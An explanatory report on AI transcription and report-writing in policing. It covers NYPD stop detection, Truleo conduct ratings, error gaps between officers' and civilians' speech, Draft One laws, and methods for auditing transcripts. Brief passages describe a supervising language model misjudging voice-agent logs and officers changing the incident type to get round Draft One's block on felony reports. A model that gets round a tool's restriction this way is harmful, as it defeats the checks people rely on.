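New York police recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, according to the *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026). The team that monitors the department's street stops for a federal court reviews about 575 encounters a quarter. The court appointed a monitor after ruling in 2013 that the stops violated the Constitution and involved racial profiling. Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp and colleagues wrote the study for the current monitor, Mylan Denerstein.

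Police supervisors also review stops, but they find fewer problems than the monitor's team. In the second quarter of 2025, supervisors judged 2% of stops and 4% of frisks unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 9% and 21% unlawful. Lack of time may be one reason. The criminologist Ian Adams, who led the blind comparison of Draft One reports, says in Jeff Asher's podcast *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that properly reviewing an hour of footage takes at least an hour. A busy sergeant who has to choose five videos a week will probably avoid long incidents, such as a six-hour standoff.

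Software can scan every transcript and pick out the recordings most worth watching, even if nobody has complained. This matters most for encounters that leave no other record. When retired judges reviewed New York footage for an earlier study, more than half of the unreported stops they found had not ended in an arrest, so there was no arrest report either.

### Finding unreported stops in New York

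A stop is an encounter in which the person is not free to leave, and New York police officers must file a report for each one. For lower-level encounters, they only have to label the video. An officer who labels a stop as a lower-level encounter, by mistake or on purpose, therefore keeps it out of the stop records.

Voigt and colleagues trained software to recognise stops from Axon's automatic transcripts, using human corrections where they had them. Retired judges or the monitor's team had already watched the footage and classified each encounter. The most useful model was a fairly simple statistical one that learned how strongly each word or short phrase indicated a stop. The researchers balanced the test data so that guessing would be right half the time.

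| What the software had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctly labelled stops and correctly labelled lower-level encounters | 91.0% |
| Stops and lower-level encounters in all the data | 81.7% |
| Unreported stops and real lower-level encounters | 72.9% |
| Lawful and unlawful stops | 71.6% |

The researchers then simulated an audit of 1,156 encounters that officers had labelled as lower-level. The monitor's team had found that 216 of them (18.7%) were actually stops. Of the 300 encounters that the software rated most likely to be stops, about 109 (36.3%) were. Reviewers who watched 300 randomly chosen encounters would have found about 56, roughly half as many.

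The researchers' citywide projection is less reliable. They suggest that reviewers could check the top 3% of lower-level recordings, about 5,490 a month, and find that nearly all were unreported stops. The estimate is based on seven recordings, which were 3% of the unreported stops in the sample but only 0.6% of the encounters. At 0.6%, the monthly figure would be about 1,100.

The study's software also rated lower-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people as 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than comparable encounters with other people. Transcription errors could have affected this result. If the recogniser lost more of what Black civilians said, officers' commands would make up more of the transcript, and the encounter could look more like a stop. The study's evaluation of the transcripts does not give error rates by race, so it does not show whether this happened.

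### Feedback from software to officers

Some departments use software to rate how officers speak to the public. The best-known product, Truleo, works from automatic transcripts. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two preregistered randomised trials of this kind of auditing. They took place in Aurora, Colorado, where the police were under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), and in Richland County, South Carolina, where the sheriff's department had no outside oversight.

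The researchers randomly assigned officers to three groups. One group worked as usual, one saw its own ratings on a dashboard, and one received the ratings through a supervisor. About 220 officers took part in Aurora, and a Stirm Group press release gives 180 for Richland.

In Aurora, substandard conduct fell significantly. An early summary of the results, cited in The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, reported a 57% drop over six months in profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language. In Richland, highly professional interactions became more common, and Adams told Asher that deputies used up to about 80% more explanatory language. Ratings sent straight to officers did more to encourage good conduct, while ratings sent through supervisors did more to reduce bad conduct.

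*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports weaker effects from a separate six-month trial in two Arizona departments. Officers with access to Truleo got more high ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. The combined result for both departments was less certain because it depended on how the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

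Better ratings do not necessarily mean better treatment. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that Truleo gave officers credit for using more than 25 words in an explanation, and that some officers told the researchers they were deliberately tailoring what they did to the scoring rules. A driver may still benefit from an explanation that the officer gave only for the score. But the rating mostly reflects the officer's side of the conversation, and a transcript may not show whether the driver understood, objected or agreed.

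### Officers' words and the public's

Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, measured how well software transcribes each side. They had human transcripts of 1,040 traffic stops that one police department made in a month. They used most of these to fine-tune (further train) Whisper, an existing speech recogniser, then tested it on 20 stops by officers whose recordings it had not been trained on. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the large version of Whisper.

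| Speaker | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Black officers | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| White officers | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Black members of the public | 66.5% | 43.6% |
| White members of the public | 75.1% | 49.1% |

Fine-tuning removed at least a third of the errors for nearly every group, but the public's WER was still more than three times the officers'. The table may also understate how much of the public's speech was lost. The researchers removed the human transcribers' "unintelligible" marks before scoring, so words the transcribers could not make out did not count as missing.

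Some of the errors were plausible. When a speaker said that something had "expired" in December, the original Whisper produced "The fire started in December." Fine-tuning fixed that error, but the fine-tuned model still produced "It's going to be a bad traffic" for a passage the human transcribers could not make out. Field and colleagues found this model's invented phrases especially hard to spot without the audio, because they sounded like things people say at a traffic stop.

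These scores also depended on people marking where each person spoke. When software had to find the officers' speech by itself, the WER on that speech rose from 12.8% to 31.5%.

The 2023 figures are now old, and recognisers have improved since. The New York study gives a more recent figure for a commercial service. Across 341 recordings from 2022, Axon's transcripts had an average WER of 31% and a median of 27%. Voigt and colleagues do not separate officers from the public, so their figures cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. (An appendix says that officers have the higher WER and cites Field and colleagues, who found the opposite.)

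Speaker attribution was worse, as in Piza and Reid's test. The usual measure, the diarisation error rate, is the total time during which software misses speech, detects speech that is not there or assigns speech to the wrong person, divided by the total speaking time. The average was 0.706, which the researchers call "largely unusable". Wrongly assigned speech alone accounted for 0.254, or about a quarter of the speaking time.

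### Microphone distance and dialect

Field and colleagues attribute the gap between officers and the public mainly to distance from the camera and to the public's short, infrequent remarks. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in footage from Rochester, New York. The software usually captured officers' speech well because they were close to the microphone, but it had more trouble with civilians and overlapping speech. Transcripts also got worse during shouting or chaos, when a reviewer may most need to know what people said.

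Dialect does not appear to explain the gap between officers and the public in the 2023 test. The recogniser did slightly better on Black members of the public than on white ones, but the difference was not significant. This comparison used only 250 remarks, so one badly recorded stop could have changed the result. The comparison between officers and the public is more reliable, because the officer and driver at each stop were recorded by the same camera on the same street.

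The test therefore does not show that dialect is harmless. Koenecke and colleagues found a large racial gap in 2020 using interviews in which no speaker was far from the microphone. On body-camera footage, distance and dialect could worsen each other's effects, because a recogniser relies more on its predictions of likely wording when the sound is weak. Researchers could test this by recording speakers of several dialects with a near and a distant microphone at the same time.

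### How lost words affect what reviewers see

Suppose a department searches its transcripts for particular phrases. As a rough illustration, treat 1 minus the WER as the chance that the software gets a word right, and assume that errors fall independently. Using the 2023 results, the chance is about 0.87 for an officer's word and 0.54 for a civilian's. The chance that a four-word phrase survives intact is then

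officer: 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57

civilian: 0.54⁴ ≈ 0.085

The search would find an officer's "get on the ground" 57% of the time and a civilian's "you are hurting me" 8.5% of the time. If each person said the phrase three times, the chance of finding it at least once would be 92% for the officer and 23% for the civilian.

Errors in real recordings tend to cluster. A siren may drown out a whole sentence and leave the next one clear, so complete phrases are probably transcribed correctly more often than this calculation suggests. Single words are also transcribed correctly more often than phrases. In New York, the automatic transcripts included "search" in 80 of the 93 encounters where human transcribers had recorded it, and "consent" in four of six.

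Searching transcripts for phrases can also widen the accuracy gap between dialects. If the software gets a word right with probability a for one group and b for another, it is (a/b)ᵏ times as likely to transcribe a k-word phrase correctly for the first group. With word accuracies of 60% and 50%, it transcribes a four-word complaint correctly 13% of the time for the first group and 6% for the second. The first group's complaints are then about twice as likely to reach a reviewer, although its word accuracy is only a fifth higher.

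A model that uses many words, like the one in New York, depends less on any single phrase. But civilians' words still matter, because unreported stops were more likely than reported ones to include civilians pushing back. The model correctly classified 87.6% of encounters with human-corrected transcripts and 81.2% with automatic ones. Better transcripts may not explain the whole difference, since the corrected transcripts all came from one set of encounters, while the automatic ones included a second set that was harder to classify. Running the model on corrected and automatic transcripts of the same encounters would give a fairer comparison.

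Losing a civilian's words can matter even more when they concern consent to a search. Voigt and colleagues looked at 1,770 encounters in which officers said they had asked for consent. In about 2.7% of them, the transcript contained "don't consent", "not consent" or "no consent", nearly always spoken by a civilian. In 51% of those cases, officers had nevertheless recorded that the person consented. The researchers could find these contradictions only because the transcripts had preserved the refusals. If the software had turned "I don't consent" into "I consent", the transcript would have supported the officer's record.

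Reviewers can correct the software's false alarms by watching the flagged footage, but they never see the encounters it missed. If the software flags 8.5% of problem encounters, even perfect reviewers would miss more than nine in ten, and reviewers who overlook some of the flagged problems would miss more. Most departments also delete recordings after 90 days unless they are part of an investigation, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, after which nobody can check them for missed problems.

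Even so, imperfect software can find misconduct in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched. But a department could be misled if it treats a low number of flags as proof that little is going wrong, or compares groups by how often the software flags their encounters. Voigt and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor's random audits, because the audits show how common unreported stops are.

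Software that analyses video could find some of what transcripts miss, such as an officer drawing a gun without speaking. The Princeton researchers tested 12 AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on public body-camera footage. The best correctly identified actions such as handcuffing in about 77% of one-minute clips. Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but images alone would still not show whether the person had agreed to a search.

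Outsiders can rarely test these systems, because the police control the footage. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent tests of the product's claimed benefits. It also argues that the public should own body-camera footage, so that researchers and oversight bodies can use it.

### Text logs of voice agents

A voice agent is an AI program that talks with people, for example to take a payment by phone. In one common design, a recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The log stores both sides of the conversation as text. The agent's side is exact because its words began as text, but the caller's side includes any errors the recogniser made. Police transcripts have a similar imbalance. Most callers speak close to their phones, though, so dialect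 may matter more in these calls than distance from the microphone.

Suppose a caller says "I can't pay on Friday", the recogniser transcribes this as "I can pay on Friday", and the agent schedules the payment. A supervisor who reads the log sees an agent doing what the caller asked, and a language model checking the log would probably conclude the same. If this happened in 6% of one group's calls and 2% of another's, a reviewer with only the text could rate the agent as equally good at following both groups' instructions. If the caller objected, the supervisor might notice the error, but only if the same recogniser transcribed the objection correctly.

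Other voice agents process the sound directly. If a separate recogniser writes the log, the text may not match what the agent responded to. The agent might correctly hear "can't" and take no action on the payment, while the log contains "can". A supervisor would then blame the agent for ignoring a request that the caller never made.

One possible remedy is to have the supervising model listen to the audio, but this does not always improve its judgments. *Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested AI models on recordings of African-accented speech, each paired with a written statement. The models had to decide whether the recording supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open. People checked the correct answers by listening to the recordings. A supervisor of voice agents has to answer similar questions, such as whether a caller agreed to a payment, though the study did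 not test supervision itself.

On medical recordings, systems that transcribed the speech and then passed the transcript to a language model did better than models that worked directly from the audio. The best combination, Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, was right 73.9% of the time. All the models were openly available, and the language models were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

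The type of mistake also depended on which language model read the transcripts. All three combinations in the table used the same version of Whisper.

| Language model | Supported statements identified | Contradicted statements identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.3% | 92.7% |

If the Llama model supervised payment calls with the same pattern of errors, it would usually confirm real agreements but often miss cases where the log recorded "agreed" and the caller had refused. Mistral would catch refusals more often but fail to confirm many real agreements. A company whose supervising model misses refusals therefore cannot assume that the speech recogniser caused the error.

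## What current rules require to be kept and checked

Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft that AI writes for a report. The law does not require them to keep the officer's edits or the transcript the draft was based on, and it sets no retention period for the recording. If the officer misses a transcription error, the first draft and the final report will both contain it, and it can be found only by checking the recording. Utah requires a disclosure and a signature. Neither state requires anyone to test the software's accuracy by dialect or accent.

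### A frog and a false threat

The Heber City police report that said an officer had turned into a frog became news around the world in January 2026. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says a local television station identified the program as Draft One, which the department was testing alongside a rival, Code Four. Sergeant Rick Keel said the department learned from the episode how important it is to correct AI drafts. The department kept using AI and added more review.

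Nobody was likely to believe that report, but a Draft One error that came to light in Australia in October 2026 was much more believable. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes the case. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman had said there were no threats. An officer testing the software on an old case was able to find the error because the footage still existed.

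Hundreds of American police departments now use Draft One. During a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. Code Four, founded in April 2025, has about 165 agencies as customers. In New Jersey, officers in towns including Mount Holly and Eastampton rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

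Nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, as Fradella and White point out. A defendant might accept a plea bargain partly because the report records a threat that was never made, and there would then be no trial at which a lawyer could play the footage.

### The first machine draft

Axon's Draft One kept no drafts when EFF (2025) investigated it. EFF warned that California police could not lawfully use such a program if the state passed Senate Bill 524. The state passed the bill that October, and Axon then added a feature for keeping original drafts.

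The bill, now California Penal Code section 13663, defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and requires the agency to keep it for as long as it keeps the official report. The official report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true and correct.

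A lawyer can compare the two texts to see what changed between them, but not always what went wrong. Suppose a suspect says there is gum in the car:

| First AI draft | Final report | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "gun" | "gum" | Someone changed the word |
| "gum" | "gun" | Someone changed the word |
| "gun" | "gun" | Nothing |

In the first two rows, the lawyer knows which word to check against the recording. The third case is the most dangerous, because the officer missed the error and the comparison gives the lawyer no reason to check. Keeping the first draft therefore helps show how much officers edit, but it is a poor way to find the errors they overlook.

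The law also covers only some uses of speech recognition. It applies to software that drafts a narrative from camera footage or an officer's dictated report. It does not apply when an officer reads an automatic transcript and then writes the report unaided, although a wrong word in the transcript can still end up in the report.

Outside California, a department may have no saved first draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says the setting for retaining drafts is off by default so that departments can update their policies before they start storing drafts. The setting is available only to American agencies, so an Australian force that used Draft One on live cases could not use it to find out whether an invented threat came from the software or from an officer's edits.

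Even with a retained draft, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a false statement came from the recording or from the officer. Before Draft One writes the narrative, officers can speak or type extra details for it to include. The system does not store these details, and its audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. Officers can also discard a draft, add details and generate another. Axon describes the retained original as the version an officer reviews before inserting it into the report, so it is unclear whether the system also keeps discarded drafts.

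### The edits and the audit trail

California's final law requires agencies to keep only the first draft of a report. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to keep every draft created before the final report. Draft One does not save the edited versions, so intermediate changes are lost unless the department's own records system saves them.

Comparing the first draft with the final report can miss edits that cancel each other out. If an officer corrects "gun" to "gum" and a supervisor later changes it back, the two versions will match. A full edit history would show that the officer, who was at the scene, thought "gun" was wrong.

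California requires an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. This is an improvement on what EFF found in 2025, when police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for "Draft One", the name of Axon's program. Axon now lets departments run a report on how their officers use Draft One.

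The audit trail can also reveal some attempts to get round a department's rules. By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or arrests, though departments can lift both restrictions. Officers enter the incident type themselves. If the software blocks a request and the officer then changes the type to get a draft, the log records both attempts, but not whether the officer listened to the suspect before signing.

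### The recording

California's audit trail must identify the footage, but the section sets no minimum retention period for that footage. If a department deletes footage after 90 days but keeps its reports for ten years, the audit trail for a minor incident could refer to a deleted recording for most of those ten years.

Axon offers a setting that deletes the original draft when the department deletes its footage. It advises departments that must keep reports longer to leave the setting off and keep all drafts indefinitely. Following this advice would keep a California department within the law, but once the footage is deleted, nobody can check the draft against what the suspect said.

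Some users may be unable to play the footage even while it exists. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, people in that role can by default read transcripts but cannot play the recordings. They can still use Draft One. An administrator can change this permission, and should for anyone who has to review a report.

The officer's own speech may also introduce a mistake into the recording. Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat what members of the public say, which can preserve words the microphone would otherwise have missed. But if an officer misunderstands a speaker of African American English (AAE) and repeats the wrong words, the software may transcribe the officer's version more clearly than the original. Axon also advises officers who can translate another language to do so aloud, since Draft One supports only English. A reviewer checking a repetition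 or translation has to listen to the member of the public as well as the officer.

Police interviews with suspects in England and Wales are better protected, because the codes of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 require police to keep a secure master recording. But the 43 territorial forces have no common framework for transcribing interviews with software. One force can test a speech recogniser on local accents while another relies on the supplier's overall error rate. The government's January 2026 white paper on policing proposed a national centre for AI, which could give all the forces a shared test.

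American courts are considering similar software for their own hearings. *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (Williamsburg Independent, October 2026) covered work by the National Center for State Courts and described AI-assisted transcription as a promising way to make transcripts more available. Courts that adopt it will still need to keep the audio. In the Michigan case where software turned a suspect's question about a lawyer into a statement, the judge could settle the wording only by listening to the recording.

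### Signatures instead of accuracy tests

Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI helped to write, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy, according to EFF. Policing Insight reports that California became the second state to require disclosure. With a disclosure, a defence lawyer at least knows to ask for the footage. The certification is less useful against hidden errors, because an officer can read a draft that makes sense, miss the error and sign in good faith.

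Departments can configure Draft One to require officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%, before submitting a report. Axon counts moving words and filling in the bracketed gaps as changes, so at the lowest setting, an officer with a 400-word draft could meet the minimum by adding 40 words about the weather and the location, without checking anything the suspect said. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the program prompts them to sign.

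As introduced by a Utah senator, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police to publish which AI products they used and which safeguards they had turned on, including minimum editing and planted errors. The Senate passed the bill without a dissenting vote, but FastDemocracy (2026), a site that tracks legislation, records that the House struck out its enacting clause on 6 March, which stopped it becoming law. The bill would have helped the public compare departments' safeguards, but it did not require departments to report error rates for different groups of speakers.

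Other states are still deciding what to require. SmarterArticles cites August 2026 reporting that police departments in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI tools, though no Wyoming law specifically required police to disclose AI use in a report or keep the original draft. A bill introduced in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) defined the AI it covered to include report-writing software. In late November, New York lawmakers were weighing how much oversight police AI needs, according to *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026).

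General AI laws may not address unequal error in transcripts. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares four states' laws for an audience of police leaders. It describes Colorado's law as an attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination, requiring annual impact assessments for systems that make or substantially influence important decisions. Its examples of police systems that might qualify are predictive analysis and facial recognition. A transcript can influence a charge just as strongly, but a department could argue that the software only records what people say and leaves the decision to the officer or prosecutor. Texas defines AI broadly enough to include speech processing, but the duties the paper describes there concern matters such as public notice, privacy and prohibited uses.

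California generally bars suppliers from using police data for their own purposes, but allows them access for "bias mitigation" and "accuracy improvement". Axon can therefore use California recordings to find out whether its software makes more errors on AAE. The section does not require it to do so, or to tell police departments what it finds.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger requirements, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data that is sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and must examine that data for bias. A developer of speech software could hardly meet that standard without considering dialects and accents, although the Act does not set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. The systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for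 at least six months. The people overseeing the systems must be able to understand their limitations and remain aware of automation bias. But the logs need not include audio, so they may show that the software ran but not what the speaker said.

The high-risk list includes software that evaluates job applicants, so it should cover a program that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the answers. It also includes software that police use to assess the reliability of evidence and software that helps judges interpret facts. Transcription by itself is not on the list, and the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. A police force that used a speech recogniser only to transcribe interviews could therefore fall outside these duties, even if a court later relied on the transcript. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses. In November 2025 the European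 Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date applies.

Australia's guidance on clinical scribes relies mainly on the clinician. Ahpra, which regulates the country's health practitioners, expects them to check the accuracy of any record that AI creates for them. But a doctor who misunderstood a patient because of their accent during the appointment may accept the same mistake in the note.

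## How an audit can find where the error enters

To find where unequal error enters a transcript, auditors need a random sample of recordings, reliable reference transcripts, and the output of every stage between the microphone and the decision. They can then score each stage, and replace its output with a verified version to see how much later results change. They need the second test because the stage with the most errors may have little effect on decisions. Transcribing enough speech to detect a large gap between two groups would take roughly 50 working days, and some recordings are too poor for anyone to tell what was said.

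### Drawing the sample

British police mostly review body-camera footage after a complaint or an incident (Mustafa and Husain, 2026, *From Weapons to Events*). In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage, and officers reported that prosecutors often could not view it. Complaints are a poor guide to transcription errors, because people who never see a transcript cannot complain about it. Recordings flagged by software are also a poor guide, because the software may have missed the words that would have triggered a flag.

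Auditors should sample at random from all recordings, including those nobody has flagged. They should work from a list of recordings, because a list of transcripts would leave out any recording for which the software produced no text.

A simple random sample may contain too few dialect speakers. If they appear in 500 of a force's 10,000 interviews, a sample of 200 would include about ten of those interviews. Auditors can instead draw 100 interviews at random from those with dialect speakers and 100 from the rest, then weight each group by its share of all interviews when they calculate figures for the whole force.

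Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n > 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap in word error rate (WER) that the auditors want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The two z values depend on the risks the auditors accept of reporting a false gap and of missing a real one. With common z values, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a gap of 10 points, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 140 per group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

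Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little. The results for those people become more precise, but they may still be unusual members of their group. Ten minutes from each of 100 people therefore gives a better estimate for the group than 100 minutes from each of ten.

Auditors need larger samples to measure rare errors. If they check 35 interviews and find no false admissions, the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

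### Making the reference transcripts

Two people who know the dialect should transcribe each recording, labelling the speakers and marking anything they cannot make out. They should not see the existing transcript, which could influence what they hear, or know what the case is about. They should then compare their versions, replay the passages where they differ, and mark a passage as uncertain if they still disagree.

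In some forensic laboratories, according to Harrington, a second person checks the first person's draft transcript, while in others each person makes a separate transcript. Separate transcripts suit an audit better, because the differences between them show where the reference transcript is unreliable.

Correcting a machine draft is cheaper than writing a reference from scratch, but it can bias the reference. Mustafa and Husain tested AI systems on 27 public police videos. Their annotators corrected transcripts from Whisper and lists of events that two other AI models had proposed. The researchers warn that such proposals can anchor annotators, who may also overlook events the models missed. The researchers left those two models out of the comparison. Otherwise, any mistake the annotators failed to correct would have counted in the models' favour.

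### How style counts as error

Even careful transcribers write the same speech differently. One keeps every "um" and repeated word, while another removes them. WER counts these differences as errors, although both versions may be reasonable.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for African American English (AAE). It compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews, one made by linguists, three by professional transcribers and two by speech recognisers. WER between the human transcripts ranged from about 10% to 20%. The speech recognisers' WER also shifted by about 5% depending on which human transcript was the reference.

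These disagreements exceed the 8.45% WER that Ginjala and colleagues measured for Qwen3-ASR on other recordings of Black speakers. Some disagreements in Heuser's study were real mistakes, but the largest category the researchers identified was whether to keep fillers, false starts and repetitions, followed by AAE grammar. The study had no standard English recordings for comparison, so it does not show how much transcription style adds to the measured gap between dialects.

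The choice of reference can change which system looks better. Suppose a speaker says "um he he done left". One system leaves out "um" and the repeated "he", while the other keeps them but drops "done", which marks the action as completed.

| Output | WER against "um he he done left" | WER against "he done left" |
|---|---|---|
| "he done left" | 0.40 | 0 |
| "um he he left" | 0.20 | 0.67 |

An auditor who used only the word-for-word reference would prefer the system that lost part of the meaning. Mei and colleagues found a similar reversal when real products transcribed the speech of people with aphasia. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service when the researchers cleaned the texts lightly before scoring, and significantly worse when they also removed fragments and repetitions.

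The researchers asked six people with aphasia which transcript style they preferred, and all six chose the most heavily cleaned one because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Some also thought less tidy transcripts would be useful for tracking progress in speech therapy. In a police interview, a false start may be evidence, so a court might want to keep it. Auditors should ask both the people who speak the dialect and those who use the transcripts which style they prefer, and report results for more than one style.

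Software can also have an advantage when an audit compares its output with transcripts by the company's own transcribers. In Heuser's study, the recogniser from Rev, a transcription company, agreed closely with transcripts from Rev's human transcribers, who follow the same style guide as the people who produced its training data. Under that guide, transcribers should "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". With AAE, they may have to choose between the two. If they change "he done left" to "he left", software that makes the same change will look accurate.

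Ordering a transcript from people who know the dialect may not be enough either. The researchers ordered one of the Rev transcripts with an African American accent label, hoping to get transcribers familiar with AAE. That transcript and the ordinary Rev transcript were more alike than any other pair of human transcripts, and the same people may have worked on both. Auditors should test transcribers on recordings whose wording the auditors already know.

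### Dialects without a standard spelling

Auditors can use two remedies that Mansoor and colleagues describe to avoid marking correct words as wrong in Arabic dialects. One is to agree on spelling conventions, and the other is to score transcripts against several correct texts. Auditors can then count a word as correct if it matches an accepted spelling in any of those texts.

The same method works for AAE words with more than one spelling. For the man in the California jail who said "I'm fitna be admitted", auditors could accept "fitna" and "finna", but they should reject the transcript's "fit to", which changed the meaning. Speakers of the dialect should agree on the accepted spellings before anyone sees the software's output, or the auditors may excuse its mistakes as spelling variants.

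### Scoring each stage

A WER for the final transcript cannot show at which stage a word went missing. The table lists what auditors can measure at each stage, separately for each group of speakers.

| Stage | What to compare | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The two human transcribers' versions | Share of speech that neither could make out |
| Segmentation | All speech in the recording and the speech that reached the recogniser | Share of speech lost |
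| Speaker attribution | The speaker labels and the reference | Share of words under the wrong name |
| Recognition | The first draft and the reference | WER, omissions and meaning-changing errors |
| Correction or summary | The new text, the first draft and the reference | Errors repaired, errors added and important omissions |
| Human review | The text before and after review | Share of errors removed and number added |
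| Decision | The actual decision and one based on verified evidence | Share of decisions that differ |

Mansoor and colleagues' test of whispered speech shows why an audit should score the early stages separately. Whisper had a WER of 10.1% on 16 whispered messages from one reader. When the researchers placed a speech detector before it to discard apparent silence, WER rose to 51.4%. An auditor who saw only the final transcripts might have replaced the recogniser, although the main problem was that the detector had discarded much of the speech.

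The researchers could separate these stages only for the systems they ran themselves. When a commercial service left out a word, they could not tell whether its speech detector or its recogniser had dropped it. A police force that wants to audit a product should therefore require the supplier to provide the intermediate outputs.

An audit should also score speaker attribution separately. In Mustafa and Husain's test, the system that did best overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example a member of the public instead of an officer, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The test used public videos, most of them republished by news outlets. These videos over-represent serious incidents, so the figures do not estimate the error rate in a typical encounter.

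People have to read each error in context to count the ones that change the meaning. Two readers can do this independently, without knowing which system or group the transcript came from, although the dialect may reveal the group. Auditors should report these errors per 1,000 words and count omissions separately.

### Giving each speaker equal weight

One talkative speaker can distort a group's average. Suppose nine speakers each say 1,000 words and the software gets 10% of them wrong, while the tenth speaker says 11,000 words and it gets 40% wrong. Pooling all the words gives a WER of 26.5%, although nine of the ten speakers have a WER of 10%. Averaging the speakers' individual rates gives 13%. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a rate for each speaker first.

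Alongside the average, auditors should report results for the tenth of speakers whom the software understands worst, because an average can hide them. Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes exclude a speaker whom the software understands much worse than the rest of a small group, because the cause may be that person's voice rather than the dialect. This can make sense when the aim is to isolate the effect of a dialect, but if the aim is to find out who might be harmed, the excluded person may matter most.

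An average for a broad group can hide similar differences within it. Mei and colleagues found an average WER of 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for people with fluent aphasia (who can produce full sentences) and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia (who struggle to produce words). The best system also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so an organisation that chose a system by its overall average could choose badly for the people it serves.

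Uncertainty also has to be calculated by speaker. If software mishears someone's "aye" once, it will probably do so again, so 100 utterances from one person provide less information than one utterance from each of 100 people. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, describe a way to allow for this. Auditors who want to apply it to a gap between two groups can follow these steps:

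1. Draw speakers at random from each group, putting each one back after the draw, until the new sample has as many speakers as the original.
2. Keep all the words of every speaker drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Liu and Peng tested resampling whole blocks on simulated data in which errors were strongly related within blocks of 30 utterances. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary method, which resamples single utterances, did so only 41.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for intervals from whole blocks. On real recordings of meetings, the block intervals were about twice as wide as the ordinary ones. An auditor who treats utterances as independent may therefore report a gap that is due only to chance.

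If speakers' identities have been removed to comply with privacy rules, auditors can use a method from *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022). The method estimates which utterances have related errors, then resamples those utterances together.

Statistics alone cannot establish that dialect caused a gap. One group's recordings might contain more noise or longer pauses, both of which raised WER in Mei and colleagues' study. Herron and colleagues suggest comparing two middle-aged groups. Voices change little in middle age, so a large difference between the groups suggests that something else is unbalanced. Auditors can adjust for noise, but they should also publish the unadjusted gap, because a group that police record in noisier places still gets worse transcripts.

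### The replacement test

Scores for each stage show where errors occur, but not which errors change decisions. To find those errors, auditors can replace one stage's output with a verified version, rerun the later stages, and measure what changes. Software that writes summaries can be rerun on the corrected transcript, but where people review the text or make the decision, auditors need people who have not seen another version of the case.

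Auditors also need a standard for calling a decision wrong. They could ask an experienced panel to decide each case using the recording and the verified transcript, then count any decision that differs from the panel's as wrong. The panel can make mistakes too, so its members should decide independently before they compare answers.

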